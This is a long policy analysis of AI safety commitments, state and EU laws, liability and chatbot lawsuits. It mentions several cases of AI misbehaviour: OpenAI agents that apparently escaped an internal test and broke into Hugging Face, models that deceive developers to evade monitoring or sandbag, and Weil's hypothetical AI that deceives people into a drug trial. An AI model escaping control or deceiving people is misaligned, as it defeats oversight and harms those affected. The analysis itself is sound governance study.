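| Deadline | None, though companies said they would start immediately | February 2025 for publication | None reported at signing, but officials later announced dates |
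| Outside checking | Outside experts test some models, but nobody checks whether companies keep the promises | Anyone can read the frameworks, but nobody has to check whether companies follow them | An auditor whom the company hires |

Companies did best on the promise that was easiest to check. Anyone could see in February 2025 whether Meta had published a framework, and Meta would have been embarrassed to attend the Paris summit without one. A company that promised in 2023 to advance safety research could cite almost any project as evidence. Three rounds are too few to prove that precise promises work better, and publishing a document is much cheaper than delaying a product. But the pattern fits the idea that companies keep inexpensive promises when people would notice if they broke them.

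The 2026 accord is the first of the three to require an outsider to assess a company's controls as a whole. This could be a large improvement on the Seoul commitments, which left researchers to judge companies from the companies' own documents. An outside auditor may see test records, monitoring logs and staff complaints that Stelling and colleagues could not. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

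Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler check. Six months after making a commitment, each company would publish a report on what it had done to meet it. This would also help show whether the commitment caused any additional work. A useful report would also say which actions the company had planned or completed before it signed. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments.

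### The case for promises

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can start almost at once. The Seoul signatories had nine months to write their frameworks, and the six companies signed the Joint Commitment soon after the Hugging Face break-in. A federal law was not an available alternative, because Trump opposes one and Congress was at an impasse, as Duball reports. Even a weak promise may be better than waiting several years for a strong law, provided that it doesn't prolong the wait.

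Promises also don't have to prevent every kind of harm, because many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated phone calls.

Voluntary commitments also let companies try different approaches at a time, in 2023, when nobody knew what a good safety framework should contain. A law might have forced every company to copy the same bad one. Because the companies' frameworks differed, Stelling and colleagues could compare them and calculate that a framework combining the best existing answers would score 54%. When one company commits to a specific measure, its rivals also find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. Anthropic, for example,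 scored 75% for describing a senior executive responsible for risk, a role that the other companies barely mentioned or left out.

The results of such experiments can become law. Wildeford describes a sequence in which a few companies write their own policies, governments persuade others to make similar promises, the better practices become normal, and legislators require them if too many companies still fall short. Safety frameworks went through most of this sequence in about two years, from Anthropic's first policy in 2023 to California's SB 53 in 2025.

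The promises gave California's legislators working examples of safety plans and made it harder for companies to argue that publishing one was impossible, though the state might have required some kind of plan without them. The 2026 accord could do the same for audits. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start", and its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations.

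Voluntary commitments can also take the place of laws. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said the government would not limit AI development. The following month, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* described investors and company founders celebrating his hands-off approach, and described the United States as further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. If legislators treat the accord as a reason to delay legislation, it could reduce safety work even if all six companies honor it.

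Companies can withdraw a promise at any time before it becomes law. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The promise had still not become law in 2025, when Google dropped it, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, according to Wildeford.

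## Do safety laws make AI companies do more?

Safety laws have led AI companies to write new documents, but there is little public evidence so far that the laws have produced more testing or stronger safeguards. The laws are very new. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August. New York's and Illinois's laws don't begin until January 2027. The rules in force also resemble what the leading companies had already promised to do, so those companies can obey them without changing much.

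### What California requires

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must do five things:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.
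2. Publish a report on each new model by the day of release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
4. Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
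5. Let safety staff report serious dangers or breaches of the law without retaliation, and give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

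The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the framework, and for false statements about compliance. Nobody else can sue for these penalties. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones have to report incidents but face no fine under it if they don't.

None of this requires the developer in the running example to spend another month testing. Releasing on Monday would be a violation if the developer promised a month of testing in its framework, but it may be legal if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop the promise on Sunday, release the model on Monday and publish the change afterward.

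The law was stronger in earlier drafts. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

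The same amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The remaining protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) strongly criticizes it, partly for this reason, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A product engineer who happened to find a dangerous flaw would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

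SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe the safety work they have chosen to do. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have done much more by requiring particular safety work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, companies would have had to put safety protocols and a way to shut a model down in place before training began, undergo annual independent audits, and report incidents within 72 hours.

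### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the elements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws. The think tank calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act was at first quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. All three states now use the same $500 million revenue threshold, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows, though only New York exempts universities doing academic research.

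New York's RAISE Act also applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business outside its borders, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this in-state requirement may make the RAISE Act more likely than SB 53 to survive a challenge on those grounds.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits are meant to provide a clear way of checking whether a developer follows its own framework, which the law firm Akerman points out that California and New York both lack.

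Illinois's auditors will check each company against its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. In Illinois, large developers don't have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

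### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than the American state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act imposes these duties directly, so a company can't escape them by leaving them out of its framework.

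The Act's wording is very general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires a company to define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and explain its reasoning to the Commission in a report on each model. The company must also have outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions, such as when it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

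Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies. Comparing Meta with the signatories could therefore show only what the Code adds to the Act.

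The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the fines are worth

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fines differ enormously.

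| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for a later violation | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,500 violations to match the largest European fine. SB 1047's penalties would have fallen in between, at up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

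Suppose the developer in the running example is this company, and the law requires the extra month of testing. Skipping the month would save it $60 million. A California fine of $1 million would hardly affect the decision, even if the state was certain to find out. The maximum European fine would outweigh the savings if the company had more than a 4% chance of paying it. If a rival was about to launch, skipping the month would save $210 million, and the chance would have to be above 14%.

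Those calculations make the European law look stronger than it is, because they use the maximum fine of 3%. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and a first fine might be far smaller. Even without a rival, the developer would test only if the chance of a $100 million fine were at least 60%.

California's SB 53 may do more than its fines suggest, because a law can also work by making a broken promise more visible. Suppose a developer would lose $80 million in reputation if people learned that it had skipped a promised test, and it thinks the chance of that is 50%. The expected loss is $40 million, which is less than the test costs, so it skips the test. If mandatory reports and protected whistleblowers raised the chance to 80%, the expected loss would be $64 million, just enough to make it run the test. The fine would add less than $1 million to that.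 On this view, the best way to strengthen SB 53 would be to help outsiders discover violations, and the size of the penalty would matter much less.

### What changed after the laws took effect

The clearest effect of safety laws is that companies write new documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" written for that law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a developer's "Frontier Governance Framework", expressly designed to match the laws of all three states. Companies would have had no reason to write either document without the laws. But Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, and some practices in its new framework were years old.

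SB 53 seems to have had little effect on the companies that had published least about safety. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026. They weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some of them may fall below its revenue or training-compute thresholds. Mistral may also have given the EU a framework that the public can't see, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only when that is needed to deal with a risk. But if SB 53 mainly covers companies that already had frameworks, it can't have led to many new ones.

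The Future of Life Institute's grades don't show an obvious improvement either. From the last edition before SB 53 took effect to the first one after, one company's grade rose, three fell and four stayed the same. Such broad grades could easily miss a small effect, though a large one would probably have shown up somewhere.

Staff and testing would be better measures, but companies do not appear to have published comparable figures from before and after either law. If the laws have led to any extra safety work, it is most plausibly on companies' internal use of their models. A company that must send a state agency a summary of its risk assessments for unreleased models every three months has a reason to do those assessments properly. But the summaries are confidential, and SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging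 Face.

That break-in also exposed a gap in incident reporting. State officials said the break-in did not meet California's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require an injury or death, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

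A lawyer could argue that the break-in belonged in the fourth category, since the test was meant to provoke hacking, not an escape from OpenAI's own controls. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, said the failure to cover the break-in was a mistake.

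OpenAI did notify the EU. The Code commits signatories to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, even if nobody is hurt. This is the best available comparison of the two laws because it involves the same company and event. But it is weak evidence that the European law caused the notification, since OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make companies routinely share the lessons with one another.

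From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents for the legislature and the governor. It will combine the companies' reports and leave out their names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not how each company responded. A very low number could mean that the models are safe or that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

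The break-in seems to have influenced California politics more than SB 53 influenced OpenAI. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

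### The Midas Project's accusation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards that the framework requires for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

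The missing safeguards were meant for a model that misbehaves on its own, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did apply safeguards against people misusing the model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI therefore did not simply ignore its framework, and the dispute is about one kind of safeguard.

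OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

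This defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests could not rule the ability out, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Second, OpenAI clarified the rule on the day it may have broken it, which gives outsiders little reason to trust the explanation, even if OpenAI had always meant it that way. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, said that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

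OpenAI might be right about what its framework requires, and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards would have prevented any harm. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since. If the state did investigate, an honest misreading might not be a complete defence. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but the exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

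Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. Under SB 53, it could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law for the same conduct, and OpenAI had to publicly defend its reading of a particular sentence. This makes OpenAI more accountable, which may lead to more safety work next time or to more careful wording.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its safety framework but barely regulates how demanding that framework must be. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The law therefore seems to reward vague commitments. A company that writes "we will test every model for 30 days" can be fined for stopping after 20, but is much harder to catch if it writes "we will test models as appropriate".

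AI companies' safety frameworks were already vague before the penalties existed. In April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI added its clause about relaxing requirements in response to rivals.

The vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined also date from 2025, when California could not yet fine anyone under SB 53. Cohere, which scored lowest, was probably too small to count as a large developer under the law, so fear of fines can't be the main reason for its wording. A company has other reasons to avoid firm commitments, such as not knowing what its next model will be able to do.

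Anthropic's framework seems to fit the objection better, because less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its promise to pause. But it gave other reasons for the change, and it had written a separate compliance framework for California. It still described the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had contained the promise, as voluntary. If the state accepts that the two documents are separate, Anthropic would have faced little legal risk by leaving the promise in the policy.

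As the two documents show, a company can also avoid being held to a promise by putting modest commitments in the document that the state enforces and ambitious ones in a document that it doesn't. This could be better than one vague framework, because the public can still see the ambitious promises. But the penalty then applies only to the promises the company is surest of keeping.

A legal penalty tied to a company's own risk rating could also make companies slower to give their models a high rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold, but treated it as high as a precaution. That decision exposed OpenAI to the accusation, since the disputed safeguards would not yet have been an issue if it had waited for proof.

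SB 53 does give companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks, as the objection says, but there is little evidence that it has already made them vaguer. Someone could test this by scoring the 2026 frameworks on Stelling and colleagues' criteria. If the frameworks of companies covered by SB 53 had become less specific since 2025 while other companies' frameworks had not, the law would be a likely cause.

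Legislators can also reduce the incentive to make vague promises by setting a minimum. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its danger thresholds, which it can do in a few general sentences. Signatories to the European Code promise to define measurable levels of risk, so a company that writes only "severe" has broken its promise. Illinois's audits won't solve the problem, because an auditor who checks a company against its own standards can't fail it for having weak ones. The audits might even make it worse by making precise promises riskier.

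### Evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would greatly strengthen SB 53. Large developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside the companies and oversee them independently. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

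| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^25 calculations |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Outside oversight | The company describes its use of outside assessors | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside the company |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
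| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |

Incident reporting would also cover escapes like the one that reached Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill expands the list of catastrophic risks to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable.

The new definition of a large developer would cover a company that spends billions of dollars on training but has almost no sales, which SB 53 would treat as small until its revenue grew. Research spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company can build something dangerous, though a company could try to understate it by labelling some research as product development.

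Embedded evaluators could make it harder for companies to rely on vague promises. In the running example, an evaluator would be present when the safety team asked for another month of testing and the managers refused. An outside auditor might learn of the disagreement a year later, and only if someone had recorded it. If the state assigns the evaluators, a company also can't hire whichever auditor is most lenient. And if the state could block a dangerous release, the developer could no longer choose to release the model and accept the penalty.

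The arrangement would depend heavily on the evaluators. They would need to understand systems that few people outside the companies understand, and the companies can usually pay people with that knowledge more than a state can. An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers for a year may come to see problems as they do, or may hope for a job there. An evaluator could also be too cautious, because the public would blame the evaluator for a disaster but might never notice that a useful product arrived late. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

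AB 1's supporters include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is a sponsor, and the Assembly's speaker, who is a co-author. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, lists several OpenAI employees who welcomed it and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will support it. Their employers may take a different view once lawyers have read the details. The legislature could also weaken AB 1, as it weakened SB 53. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on the same day as SB 27, which would let the state limit how much computing power goes into frontier AI research, so companies may direct most of their opposition at SB 27.

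Some defenders of SB 53 never expected it to add much safety work of its own. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that better rules will need, and it could be worthwhile for that alone. This argument is weaker, however, because the state received no mandatory report of the year's most informative incident.

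### A federal law could override the states

Congress could replace all of these state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

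The draft would still regulate frontier developers. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as a federal version of the approach taken by California, New York and Illinois, with an added compliance system modelled on American product-safety law. Companies would have to be open about how they reduce risks and about safety incidents.

If Congress had passed such a law in early 2026, it might have reduced safety work very little, because the state laws it displaced were similar to each other and to industry practice. The reduction would be larger if California passed AB 1 first. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. The federal law could also delay Illinois's audits. If it took effect in July 2027 and covered them, the first audits could not begin until July 2030,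 two and a half years late.

A national law would protect a careful company from rivals in every state and avoid the constitutional challenges that a state law may face. It would also reduce reporting costs, because companies could file one set of reports instead of three. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

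The draft would be more likely to increase companies' safety work if it applied the same principle throughout, overriding only state rules weaker than its own. States could then keep trying stronger measures, such as embedded evaluators, but companies would lose some of the simplicity they want from a single national law.

Uncertainty about whether Congress will override state AI laws may already discourage companies from preparing for them. A developer deciding in 2027 whether to hire fifty people to prepare for California's rules will hesitate if Congress could cancel those rules six months later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states have increasingly regulated AI even though President Trump warned them not to in December 2025. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing after the Democrats' victory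 in the midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

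## Does the risk of being sued lead to more safety work?

The risk of lawsuits probably leads AI companies to do more about harms that are common enough to get them sued, such as chatbots that encourage suicidal teenagers. It is less likely to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Unlike the laws in the last section, liability doesn't require a legislature to act first, because American courts already expect everyone, including AI companies, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property.

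### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the usual rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Economists still use a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The developer in the running example would fail this test by releasing its model on Monday, since another month of testing costs $100 million and would prevent $300 million of expected harm. Jurors rarely have such precise figures, so they rely on expert witnesses, safety laws and what other companies do.

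Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because few companies develop it and the danger may be unusually large, but courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category. Defective products have their own rules, which impose strict liability in some respects and differ between states. Courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

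The rule affects how much the developer gains from the month of testing. Suppose every victim of the $30 billion disaster sues, the developer can pay them all, and the court thinks a reasonable company would have tested.

| | Expected damages if it releases on Monday | Expected damages if it tests first | What testing saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
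| Negligence | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |

Negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to test than strict liability does, because a careful company owes no damages. But it gives the developer no reason to do more than a court would expect. Strict liability gives it a reason to take any precaution that makes a disaster less likely, including those a jury would never think to ask about, such as starting a research project two years earlier.

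Neither rule has to work perfectly. As before, strict liability is enough if the developer expects to pay more than 20% of the damages. Negligence is enough if it expects to pay more than 10%.

### Shavell's comparison

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

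Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks of their own products, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator that writes one rule for every model will require too much testing of some and too little of others, while a company that expects to pay for accidents can use what it knows about its own model to decide how much to test. Frontier developers know more than governments about their models, but they don't always know enough to judge the risks. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the company had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

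The next two factors favour regulation. A company has too little reason to prevent harm if it can't pay for all of it or may never face a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password is stolen may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Cases can take years or even decades to reach a judgment. Some harms, such as election interference, don't leave anyone with the kind of injury that courts compensate.

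Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone claims to have been harmed, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to check and a single large lawsuit can occupy dozens of lawyers for years.

The balance therefore depends on the type of harm. A customer who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may know whom to sue, and the company can easily pay for harm to one person. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the victims may not know whom to sue, and the company may be unable to pay for all the harm.

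Governments can also combine liability with safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither is always better and that using them together is generally best. Suppose a law requires 30 days of testing, which is about right for the average model. A company that knows its new model is unusually dangerous may test for 60 days because it fears a lawsuit. The 30-day requirement still applies to companies that have too little money to fear one.

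Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. They see liability as a stopgap until good regulation exists and a supplement afterwards, since courts usually don't accept compliance with regulations as proof that a company was careful enough.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.3% to 0.2%, and that the company could pay at most $200 billion. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $1 billion, but it reduces the company's expected payments by only $200 million, from $600 million to $400 million. If the precaution costs $500 million, the company won't take it, even though the expected benefit to society is twice the cost.

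The company is judgment-proof for the other $800 billion, and this also affects which precautions it chooses. An emergency system that limited the damage to $300 billion would reduce the expected harm by $2.1 billion, but the company would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. A judgment-proof company may therefore neglect plans for containing a disaster even more than it neglects preventing one.

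A limit of $200 billion is realistic for a large AI company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. It could normally raise much more by selling shares, but few investors would buy them if it had just caused a $1 trillion disaster. Its suppliers might also be claiming the same money as the victims.

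Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think enormous damages are unfair, which would further widen the gap between the harm a company causes and what it pays. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody could sue.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. This would make companies pay for the risk of harms they could never compensate.

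Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done something catastrophic. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would also pay for having risked that catastrophe.

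In the trillion-dollar example, the expected harm that the company can't pay for is $2.4 billion without the precaution (0.3% of $800 billion) and $1.6 billion with it. Suppose the same flaw also causes near misses, with a 6% chance of one without the precaution and 4% with it. If a court awarded $40 billion in punitive damages for a near miss, which the company could afford, its expected punitive damages would equal those two amounts. The precaution would then save the company another $800 million, making it worth the full $1 billion.

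This depends on near misses being fairly common. If they were less than four times as likely as the disaster, the award would have to exceed $200 billion, and the company couldn't pay that either. The system would not cover a catastrophe that came without any warning.

A company might find it cheaper to prevent or hide the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil would therefore award higher damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

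Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert put the chance of the disaster at 0.03% and another at 3%, the right award would be $4 billion by the first estimate and $400 billion by the second. A jury might choose almost any amount in between.

Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients' injuries came to $100 million, the punitive award might be limited to about $900 million. The possibility of paying it would add only $18 million to the value of the precaution, rather than $800 million. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, which companies would challenge in court.

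### What happened after the chatbot lawsuits

Chatbot cases are the best test so far of whether lawsuits change AI companies' behaviour. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people talk to AI characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed product liability claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how careful it should have been.

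In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to release GPT-4o before a Google announcement. If that is true, it is evidence that competition reduced testing.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI in their state courts. They accuse it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust by being overly agreeable, and of misleading consumers about the chatbot's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. OpenAI points to protections such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

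The companies made several safety changes around the time of these suits, but they were under other pressures too.

| Lawsuit | Safety changes | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, 22 October 2024 | Character announced new protections for minors the same day. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. | A federal inquiry in September 2025, a California law on companion chatbots signed on 13 October and a Senate bill to ban them for minors on 28 October |
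| Raine, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI announced break reminders on 4 August, announced parental controls on 2 September and launched them on 29 September. | The same federal inquiry, and a Senate hearing on 16 September at which both Garcia and Matthew Raine spoke |
| Eight states, 14 October 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. | Florida's lawsuit in June, dozens of private suits and Meta's settlement with the states in August |

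Some of the changes came too early to have been caused by the lawsuits they are paired with. OpenAI announced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. It launched ChatGPT for Teens about two months before the eight states sued, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before that launch. Character must have started building its first protections before the day Garcia sued, although it may have known the suit was coming.

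Earlier suits may still have influenced ChatGPT for Teens. In June, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and a company facing dozens of suits has good reason to expect more. But the new product did not necessarily make teenagers much safer, because Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the product's protections didn't work as intended.

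Character's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the most impressive change, because the company lost users as a result. Character announced it five months after the judge let Garcia's case proceed, but only 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after the Senate bill was introduced. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. It didn't mention lawsuits, but its lawyers would probably not want it to suggest that the plaintiffs were right.

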